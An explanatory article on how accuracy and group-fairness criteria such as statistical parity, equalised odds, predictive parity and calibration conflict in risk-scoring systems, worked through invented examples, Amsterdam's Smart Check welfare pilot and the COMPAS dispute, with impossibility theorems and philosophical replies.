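# Trade-offs between accuracy and group fairness in high-stakes automated decision systems

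## What do accuracy and group fairness mean in an automated decision?

Automated decision systems estimate things about people that an organisation cannot observe directly, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again if released, whether a benefit application contains an error, or whether a borrower will default. Courts, welfare offices, lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces use these estimates to choose whom to detain, check, refuse, interview, treat or search. The estimates are often wrong, and the errors can fall more heavily on some races, sexes or nationalities than on others. Group fairness is a set of standards for judging how evenly a system flags people and makes errors across groups. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system built only to predict well will fail some of these standards, and changing it to meet one of them can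 make it less accurate.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, trace statistical risk assessment in criminal justice back to parole decisions in the 1920s, before machine learning existed. Psychologists have studied whether educational tests predict later performance fairly since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The subject became a public controversy in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending, was biased against black defendants.

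### From data to decision

Most of these systems follow the same steps. Smart Check, a welfare system that Amsterdam piloted in 2023, is a useful example because the city disclosed so much about it. Developers start with data on past cases, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome that the system is meant to predict. Amsterdam used past investigations of benefit applications, and the label recorded whether an application had been worth investigating. Developers then fit a model to the cases. A model is a formula that reproduces the labels as closely as possible from facts known at the time of the decision. Amsterdam's model used 15 such facts. None stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, though some could correlate with either.

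The model gives each new applicant a risk score, which estimates how likely the outcome is. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the system flags anyone who scores above it. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

People often review a flagged case before making a decision. In Amsterdam, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, granted or rejected the benefit. The city described these steps in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*. Human reviewers can catch a system's mistakes, but a flag may harm applicants before the review ends. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit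 their homes.

The label may differ from the outcome people care about. For example, a court may want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. The label is also missing for many people, because a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have offended if released, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

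Automated decision systems are also used outside welfare. In US bail hearings, judges consult the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to score three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new violent arrest (APPR, *How the PSA Works*). Its makers drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The tool is still in use, and JSP's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (2026) concerns its use in Oregon. Lenders predict repayment from facts such as employment and credit history. Public employment services score jobseekers. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a working recruitment system, describes an algorithm that Austria's service had for sorting unemployed people into three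 tiers, with gender and care obligations among its inputs. Health systems score patients to decide who should receive extra care. Police forces use face-matching software, which scores how alike two faces are and reports a match above a threshold.

### Accuracy and efficiency

An invented example is enough to define every measure. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a model gives each person a high or low score. In both groups, a high score means a 70% risk of the outcome and a low score means a 20% risk. The system flags everyone with a high score, which is 600 people in group A and 200 in group B.

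| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, flagged | 600 | 200 |
| Flagged, outcome true: true positives (TP) | 420 | 140 |
| Flagged, outcome not true: false positives (FP) | 180 | 60 |
| Low score, not flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged, outcome true: false negatives (FN) | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, outcome not true: true negatives (TN) | 320 | 640 |
| All people | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The four cells marked TP, FP, FN and TN make up the confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true, (TP + FN) / all. It is (420 + 80) / 1,000, or 50%, in group A and (140 + 160) / 1,000, or 30%, in group B.

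Accuracy is the share of people the system classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / all. It is 74% in group A and 78% in group B. The measure is easy to understand but has two well-known defects. First, a useless system can score well when the outcome is uncommon. A system that flagged nobody in group B would be right about 700 of 1,000 people, or 70%, only eight points below the real system, yet it would find none of the 300 true cases. Second, accuracy counts false positives and false negatives as equally bad, but hardly anyone thinks that jailing an innocent person and releasing a violent one are equally bad.

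Efficiency repairs the second defect by putting a price on each kind of error. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define it, under the name immediate utility, as the benefit of correct flags minus the cost of flagging. In counts, that is

TP − c × (TP + FP)

where c, a number between 0 and 1, is the cost of flagging one person, measured in units of the benefit from one correct flag. In their bail setting a flag means detention, and c is the cost of detaining one defendant expressed in violent crimes prevented. Flagging someone whose risk is p gains p − c on average, so it pays to flag exactly those people whose risk exceeds c. The threshold and the cost are then the same number.

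When c = 0.5, flagging the high scores in both groups yields 560 correct flags minus 0.5 × 800, a net gain of 160. Flagging all 2,000 people would yield 800 correct flags, which is every true case, minus 0.5 × 2,000, a net loss of 200. At this value of c, the two kinds of error count equally, so the most efficient rule is also the most accurate.

The best rule depends on c. A false positive loses c and a false negative loses 1 − c, so judging how much worse one error is than the other determines c. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for tools that predict reoffending, in which a false negative is between 2.6 and upwards of 15 times as bad as a false positive. The lower figure puts c at about 0.28, and the best rule in the example is still to flag only the high scores. A ratio of 15 puts c at about 0.06, below even the 20% risk of the low scorers,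 so the most efficient policy would be to flag everybody. The published estimates therefore differ enough to change the policy, and no amount of data on the 2,000 people would show which estimate is right. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the general point that a threshold reflects how the decision-maker values the four possible outcomes, and is to that extent a moral choice.

The formula also gives all crimes the same weight and all detentions the same weight. It leaves out long-run effects, which is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the utility "immediate". In a lending example from Mitchell and colleagues, equal weighting looks wrong because refusing someone a loan for education probably alters their life far more than refusing a loan of similar size for a holiday home.

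### Group fairness

Individual fairness, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. Group fairness requires some rate, such as the share of people flagged, to be equal across groups. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue that the two are often mathematically incompatible, but *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that they express the same moral concerns and rarely conflict in practice.

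The group definitions are easiest to state exactly with notation. Let Y be 1 if the outcome is true for a person and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the system flags the person and 0 otherwise. Let S be the person's score and G their group. Then P(D = 1 | G) is the probability that the system flags a member of group G.

**Statistical parity** holds when the system flags the same share of each group, so that P(D = 1 | G), or (TP + FP) / all, is equal across groups. The example is far from parity, with 60% of group A flagged and 20% of group B. Checking for parity doesn't require true outcomes, which helps where labels are missing or untrustworthy. But because the definition ignores outcomes, it allows decisions to be less accurate for one group. An office could reach statistical parity here by flagging the 200 high scorers in group B and 200 people chosen at random from group A, and then half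 its flags in A would be wrong, against 30% in B. Dwork and colleagues reject the definition as sufficient on its own for similar reasons. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate selection, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

**Error-rate balance**, also called equalised odds, compares people whose actual outcome is the same. It has two parts:

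- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) or FP / (FP + TN), must be equal across groups. In the example it is 180 out of 500 in group A, or 36%, and 60 out of 700 in group B, or 8.6%.
- The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G) or FN / (FN + TP), must be equal too. It is 80 out of 500 in group A, or 16%, and 160 out of 300 in group B, or 53%.

A person in group A for whom the outcome is not true is therefore about four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in group B. The system also misses more than half of the true cases in B. The accuracy figures don't reveal these differences. They are only four points apart because the system makes more wrongful flags in A but misses more true cases in B, and the two largely cancel. A gap in false positive rates can also appear when base rates are closer together than 50% and 30%. In a similar example from the University of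 Toronto lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the base rates are 52% and 45%, and the false positive rates are 25% and 18%.

**Predictive parity** requires that, among flagged people, the share flagged correctly be equal across groups. This share is P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), or TP / (TP + FP), so it is conditioned on the flag instead of the outcome. The example meets this criterion, since 420 of 600 flagged people in group A and 140 of 200 in group B were flagged correctly, which is 70% in both. Some analysts, including Lighthouse Reports, quote the complement, FP / (TP + FP), and call it the false discovery rate. It is 30% in both groups.

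Critics and defenders of the system can therefore both cite the same table. Mitchell and colleagues link the disagreement to each party's viewpoint. Error rates suit the people being assessed, who know whether they did anything wrong and want the same treatment as others like them. The official has only the flag when deciding and wants to know how far to trust it, so predictive parity suits that viewpoint better.

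**Calibration** concerns the score, before anyone has set a threshold. A given score must correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) is equal across groups for each score s. The example has this property by construction. (A stricter version also requires the frequency to match the number itself, so that a score of 70% comes true 70% of the time. The example meets that as well.)

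A calibrated system with only two possible scores also satisfies predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out, but one with more scores may not. Suppose the high band consisted of people with a 60% risk and people with a 90% risk, the system still flagged all of them, and each score still meant the same in both groups. If the 600 in group A split into 400 at 60% and 200 at 90%, 70% of the flags there would be correct. If the 200 in group B split into 100 at each level, the figure would be 75%. The scores would remain perfectly calibrated, but predictive parity would fail because a larger proportion of the flagged people in B would have a 90% risk.

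**False positive share** is the proportion of the whole group that is wrongly flagged, P(D = 1, Y = 0 | G) or FP / all. It is 18% in group A and 6% in group B. Amsterdam chose this measure, which is the least common of these in the research literature. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city aimed to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

The false positive share is easily confused with the false positive rate, and the difference matters. The two have the same numerator, but the share divides by everyone in the group, including the people for whom the outcome is true and whom the system could not have wrongly flagged. It follows that

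false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

and a high base rate therefore shrinks the share. If some adjustment brought group A's share down to group B's 6%, the false positive rate in A would still be 12%, against 8.6% in B. Amsterdam's own figures have the same pattern. In its first model the false positive share was 17.68% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70% for Dutch applicants, a gap of four percentage points. The false positive rates for the same two groups were 43.88% and 25.86%, a gap of eighteen.

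## Why can one system not satisfy every definition of fairness?

In the two-group example, flags were equally reliable in both groups, but the false positive rate in group A was about four times that in group B. COMPAS showed a similar pattern in real data. The argument over whether this was racial bias led several research teams to prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ.

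### The dispute over COMPAS

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial. Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, scored each defendant from 1 to 10 and labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth, according to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To compute error rates, ProPublica removed people it believed it could not follow for two years, which left 7,214, and counted medium and high scores as flags for reoffending.

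| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two people accused of petty theft. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to a black 18-year-old woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 3 to a white 41-year-old man with convictions for armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The table shows how common such errors were. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white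 defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe responded with a critique arguing that the right test was predictive parity. COMPAS did well by that test, since 63% of flags on black defendants and 59% of flags on white defendants were correct. If anything, a flag slightly understated the risk of black defendants relative to white ones.

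Both sides calculated their figures correctly from the same eight counts. They disagreed about whether error-rate balance or predictive parity is the right measure of fairness.

ProPublica did make a mistake in its rebuttal, however. It calculated how many times likelier reoffenders were to be flagged than non-reoffenders, and got 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged black defendant. But in its own table, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged black defendants. The ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and the odds for black defendants were higher to begin with.

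The most detailed published criticism came from three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They made five objections:

- Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica tested them on defendants awaiting trial.
- ProPublica merged medium and high scores into one category.
- ProPublica treated a difference in average scores as evidence of bias.
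- ProPublica ignored the standards that psychologists use to test for bias, which call for calibration.
- ProPublica drew a conclusion about race from a result that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0578).

The complaint about significance is fair, but it concerns a separate regression and does not affect the error rates. The complaint about the population applies to Broward County as much as to ProPublica, since the county was using the scores before trial. Merging the categories matters less than the criminologists suggest. When they counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap was smaller in percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates rose from about two to nearly three.

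Their main finding was that COMPAS scores were similarly calibrated for white and black defendants. In a sample of 5,278 defendants, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low band were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. Flores and colleagues concluded that COMPAS had no racial bias. These figures are good evidence that a score indicated roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both races, but they don't contradict ProPublica's error rates, which Flores and colleagues' own tables reproduce almost exactly.

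ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score after adjustment for age, sex, criminal history and actual reoffending. Adjusting for actual reoffending means comparing people with the same outcome, as error rates do, so this figure relies on the same definition of fairness and is not independent evidence. Someone who prefers calibration does not have to accept it as proof of bias.

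Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified an error in the data. ProPublica collected arrests up to April 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if they had been scored by April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored later who had not reoffended, but it kept those who had. This left 998 extra people in the data, which raised the number of reoffenders by 40%. Removing them lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates in the table are therefore too high, and so are the shares of correct flags. The false positive rates don't change, because they involve only people who did not reoffend, so the disparity in wrongful flags, ProPublica's best-known finding, remains. Barenstein also found that the overall false negative rate barely changes.

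The dispute had little immediate effect on the tool's use. The Washington Post (2016) reported that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld COMPAS in sentencing. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had changed nothing.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova's explanation is a single equation that follows from the definitions of the measures. For a group of N people, p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly.

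1. The outcome is true for pN people, and the system flags all of them except the share it misses. So TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. So FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate divides the wrong flags by the number of people for whom the outcome is not true. So FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Substituting the first two lines into the third cancels N and gives

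FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In group A of the two-group example, p is 0.5, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.16, so the right-hand side is 1 × 0.429 × 0.84 = 0.36. In group B, p is 0.3, PPV is again 0.7 and FNR is 0.533, so it is 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.467 = 0.086. These results match the false positive rates of 36% and 8.6% found by counting.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if p/(1 − p) also matches, which requires equal base rates. The only exception, for a system that correctly flags at least one person, is a PPV of 1, where no flag is wrong and both false positive rates are zero. The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so the equation still holds with better data or a better model.

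The equation also splits the gap that ProPublica found into three factors, shown in the first three rows below. The last column divides the figure for black defendants by the figure for white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| Product: false positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

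The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, though its flags were also slightly more reliable for black defendants, which partly offset this. Some gap in error rates was inevitable once Northpointe aimed for predictive parity, but it could have been a different size or appeared entirely among the false negatives. If PPV and false positive rates had both been equal across the two groups, COMPAS would have flagged a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

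The base rates here are rates of rearrest, which, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge, reflect the criminal justice system as well as the behaviour of defendants. The equation holds whatever causes the base rates to differ between groups.

Chouldechova also tested the change that ProPublica's criticism seemed to call for. She reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. ProPublica reported that the share of correct flags stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, which moved the scores further from predictive parity. If the common false positive rate was the 23% that white defendants already had, the equation implies that COMPAS would also have missed about half of the black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. That would conflict with ProPublica's suggestion that a revision of this sort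 need not reduce the ability to predict crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues have estimated how much such changes reduce public safety.

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey compared men and women in the same Broward County data and found the opposite pattern. Their error rates were almost identical, with false positive rates of 32.4% and 32.1% and false negative rates of 37.1% and 39.2%. But 47% of the men and 36% of the women reoffended, so by the equation the flags could not be equally reliable. They were correct for 63.5% of flagged men and 51.3% of flagged women. COMPAS therefore treated the sexes fairly by ProPublica's standard but was biased against women by Northpointe's.

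Making flags equally reliable for both sexes would require thresholds of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women on the ten-point scale. Downey calculated that the false positive rates would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and that the system would miss 31% of the men and 74% of the women who reoffended. Anyone who thinks one of the two standards is correct for race has to explain whether it is also correct for sex, where it leads to the opposite conclusion about the same tool.

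### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has chosen a threshold. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and two colleagues proved that the conflict is already present in the scores, so an organisation cannot avoid it by giving officials the score and leaving the decision to them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any method that sorts people into bins using the known facts about them and gives everyone in a bin the same score, a number between 0 and 1. They ask for three things:

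- **Calibration within groups.** This is the stricter version, in which a score of 0.7 comes true 70% of the time.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Among people for whom the outcome is not true, the average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Among people for whom the outcome is true, the average score is the same in both groups.

The balance conditions extend error-rate balance to scores. If scores could only be 0 or 1, the conditions would be equivalent to requiring equal false positive and false negative rates across the two groups. The theorem is that a method can meet all three conditions only when the groups have equal base rates or the known facts allow perfect prediction.

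Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof that needs only a graph. Let x be the average score of people in a group for whom the outcome is not true, and y the average score of those for whom it is. Because the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group for whom the outcome is true, so

pN = (1 − p)N × x + pN × y

which rearranges to

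1 − y = (1 − p)/p × x

Here x is a kind of false positive rate, the average risk wrongly assigned to people who do not have the outcome, and 1 − y is the matching false negative rate. If we plot these two rates for a group, every calibrated score falls on a straight line through the origin whose slope depends only on the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which cross only at the origin. The balance conditions require both groups to be at the same point, so both must be at the origin, where x is 0, y is 1 and prediction is perfect.

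In the two-group example, x and 1 − y are both 0.38 in group A, whose line has a slope of 1. In group B, x is 0.24 and 1 − y is 0.57, and the line has a slope of 2.33. Better predictions would move both groups towards the origin and eventually shrink the gaps between them, but the gaps would close only when no errors remained.

If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the three conditions can all be met. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. Even with equal base rates, both balance conditions will fail if the facts on file predict behaviour better in one group, because that group will be closer to the origin on the shared line.

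A natural compromise is to keep calibration and give up one of the balance conditions. Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration is compatible with a single error constraint, such as equal false positive rates or an equal weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates. But if the developers have already made the predictions as good as they can, the only way to meet the constraint is to make predictions worse for the group with the lower error. The best available method is to pick some members of that group at random and replace their scores with the group's base rate.

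Calibration is compatible with one error constraint in principle, but meeting that constraint can require discarding many individual scores, and a particular system may be unable to meet even one. A third group with a base rate of 40% and the same two possible scores, 70% and 20%, would have an x of 0.30, compared with 0.38 for group A. To raise the third group's x to 0.38 while keeping it calibrated, the office would have to discard the individual scores of 80% of its members. Group B can't reach 0.38 at all, because even discarding everyone's score would raise its x only to its base rate of 0.30. Equalising the false negative side also fails.

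### What changes if small gaps are acceptable?

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, since few people insist that two rates be exactly equal. If a score meets all three conditions to within a small error ε, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. As ε approaches zero, either the base rates must approach equality or prediction must approach perfection.

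How demanding this is depends on how the tolerance compares with the difference in base rates. Suppose officials accept gaps of five percentage points in the average scores. With base rates of 50% and 45%, giving everyone their group's base rate as a score meets all the conditions, so the theorem rules out nothing of importance. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the equation for the lines implies that people in group A who do not have the outcome must average 12.5% or less, and those who do must average at least 87.5%. The actual averages in the example are 38% and 62%. Few systems that predict human behaviour come close to the required figures.

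Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They study flags instead of calibrated scores, and ask how many combinations of error rates remain possible when small gaps are allowed. For false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy they derive a formula. If γ is the tolerated gap and d is the difference in base rates, the permitted share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates is

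4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of five percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, this is 75%. But equal accuracy is a weak requirement, because groups with equal accuracy can still have very different error rates, as in the two-group example.

Replacing accuracy with PPV restores the conflict that Chouldechova identified. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case, so they counted the possible combinations by computer, in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a ten-point tolerance. With a five-point tolerance, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They consider a five-point tolerance reasonable in many settings and say that base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points.

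These counts include many systems that nobody would want, because they place almost no limit on PPV or the share of missed cases. COMPAS is a useful test because its base rates were 12 points apart and both fairly close to 50%, where the count is highest. Suppose that 63% of flags on black defendants remain correct and that officials tolerate five-point gaps in PPV and in both error rates. Under Chouldechova's equation, false positive rates could then be about 30% for black defendants and 25% for white ones, far closer than the original 45% and 23%. But unless its predictions also improved, the system could catch at most 48% of the black defendants who reoffended, whereas COMPAS caught 72%.

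Bell and colleagues also ran tests on five real datasets. For each prediction task, they fixed the number of people to flag, required 30% of the flags to be wrong, and searched for a set of people that satisfied all three fairness constraints. Some of their results follow.

| Prediction task | Groups | Base rates | Share of people the system could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | Women, men | 44%, 49% | Any |
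| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 21%, 24% | Any |
| Mathematics test, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time, New York | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German test, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Ukrainian test, Ukraine | Women, men | 4%, 11% | None |

The last row is surprising because the base rates are only about six points apart. But Chouldechova's equation uses the factor p/(1 − p), which changes proportionally much more with a gap of a few points when the outcome is rare. The factor is about 2.7 times as large for men as for women on the Ukrainian test, compared with 1.2 times for employment in New York. A rule of thumb in percentage points can therefore mislead for rare outcomes, such as violent crime.

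The tests are also more favourable than real use would be. The search used everyone's true outcome, so it could choose exactly the mix of correct and wrong flags that balanced the groups. A real system must choose before the outcomes are known, using only the facts on file. The rows marked "None" are therefore strong evidence that no system could have met the constraints under those conditions. The other rows show only that a fair selection is mathematically possible, not whether anyone could train a model to make it.

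Compromise between definitions of fairness becomes harder as the number of groups grows. Bell and colleagues point out that dividing people by both race and sex produces differences in base rates at least as large as those from dividing them by either one alone, and usually larger.

### Human decision-makers

These results apply to human decisions too, although people sometimes treat them as an argument for returning decisions to judges and caseworkers. Kleinberg and colleagues place no restriction on how scores are produced, and they note that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers. Chouldechova's equation is even more general, because it needs only the four counts in a confusion matrix. If a panel of judges had flagged the same people as COMPAS without seeing a score, the false positive rates would still have been 45% and 23%. If base rates differ, a judge whose decisions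 to detain are correct equally often for both races must also have unequal error rates, unless those decisions are never wrong.

The conflict also exists in a judge's decisions, but it is harder to see there. COMPAS scored defendants whether or not the county released them, so ProPublica could find people with high scores who were released and not rearrested. When a judge detains someone, no one can observe whether that person would have been rearrested if released. This selective labels problem usually hides wrongful detentions.

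## Which definition should give way?

When base rates differ between groups, an organisation has to decide which definition of fairness to give up. Some writers would keep calibration, some error-rate balance and some statistical parity. Others think the answer depends on how the decision affects people.

### One standard for equal risk

The usual defence of risk scores starts from the principle that individuals who pose the same risk should be treated alike. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of committing a violent crime if released. A court that detains one and releases the other because of race has clearly discriminated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) therefore recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime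 would set the threshold at 25%.

A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates across groups. In the two-group example, the system flags everyone with a 70% risk and nobody with a 20% risk in both groups. The false positive rate is still 36% in group A and 8.6% in group B, because A has 600 people at the higher risk and B has 200. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and a double standard would mean using different thresholds for different groups. Error rates also count people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the threshold.

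A group's error rate can therefore improve without anyone being treated better. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to enforce low-level drug laws, mostly against black people who pose little risk of violence. If these arrests added 1,000 people with a 20% risk to group A, the system would flag none of them, and the false positive rate in A would fall from 36% to 14%. By that measure, the system would have become fairer to group A only because more people in the group had been arrested.

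They also worked out what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. The least harmful way to equalise the rates was to change the threshold from 25% to 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold fits only this order.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk.

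Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this harms both groups, because some white defendants are detained for too little gain in safety and black communities suffer crimes that the 25% threshold would have prevented. The second harm depends on most violence occurring within racial groups, and the evidence for that is too weak to support the argument. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) cites US government figures showing that 51% of violent crime, excluding homicide, was within racial groups in 2012–2015.

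Moritz Hardt and colleagues have argued that requiring equal error rates would push developers to collect better information about the group that suffers more errors. The Broward data give little support to this. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants, so the model did not lack information about black defendants. They could even equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about black defendants, which lowered the 76% to 57%, barely better than guessing. A court using those scores would have chosen which black defendants to detain almost at random.

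However, calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. If groups A and B lived in separate districts and a lender scored applicants by district alone, everyone in A would get a risk score of 50% and everyone in B 30%, and both scores would be calibrated. With a threshold of 40%, the lender would refuse all of group A, including 400 people with a 20% risk according to their files, and accept all of group B, including 200 people with a 70% risk.

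They answer that fairness comes from applying one threshold to the best available estimate of risk, and that calibration is largely a by-product. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) adds a proof that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less from the single-threshold standard. This seems right, but it makes the standard hard to audit, because an outsider would have to know which facts the lender could have used but didn't.

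The best estimate may also have to use sex or race. In Broward County, less than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A court that applied one threshold to these scores would detain some women who were less dangerous than men it released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias build in the decision-maker's interests. If bias means a departure from maximum profit, a lender that maximises profit is unbiased by definition, however its poorer applicants fare. Corbett-Davies and Goel can reply that a threshold may reflect social costs instead of profit. They also accept that groups might need different thresholds if detention did more social harm in one group, or if easier credit for one group improved the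 distribution of wealth over time. These exceptions are large enough to make the single threshold only a starting point.

### Coins, rooms and people

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues, more radically, that most statistical definitions are not requirements of fairness at all. He imagines giving each person a coin at random and then sending each person at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

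| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that were correct | 75% | 60% |

Hedden describes a predictor of coin flips that is as accurate as possible and ignores which room a coin is in. Yet it violates ten of the eleven fairness definitions he considers, including statistical parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration. The two rooms have equal base rates, so a difference in base rates can't be the cause. The violations arise because most coins in room A have a probability of heads far from 50%, while those in room B are close to 50% and therefore harder to predict. Hedden concludes that if a perfectly fair predictor can violate a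 definition, fairness does not require meeting it.

If the argument is sound, it counts against both sides in the COMPAS dispute, because the predictions in the rooms example violate both predictive parity, which Northpointe used to defend its product, and the equal error rates that ProPublica used to criticize it.

Hedden doesn't claim that rooms are like races. Room membership has no history of oppression and does not influence which coin a person gets. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of some other unfairness, such as a score that relies on race.

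Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the printed chance belongs to the coin because someone could measure it by tossing that coin many times. A court can't release the same defendant repeatedly to measure their risk, so it estimates the risk from what other people did. In their example, a car insurer could set a driver's premium either from that driver's own record or from data on many drivers, some of them similar to that driver. The second method doesn't treat the driver as an individual, which they consider wrong unless something outweighs it. Good overall results might outweigh it only if the harm from mistakes is in proportion across groups, which equalised odds might test.

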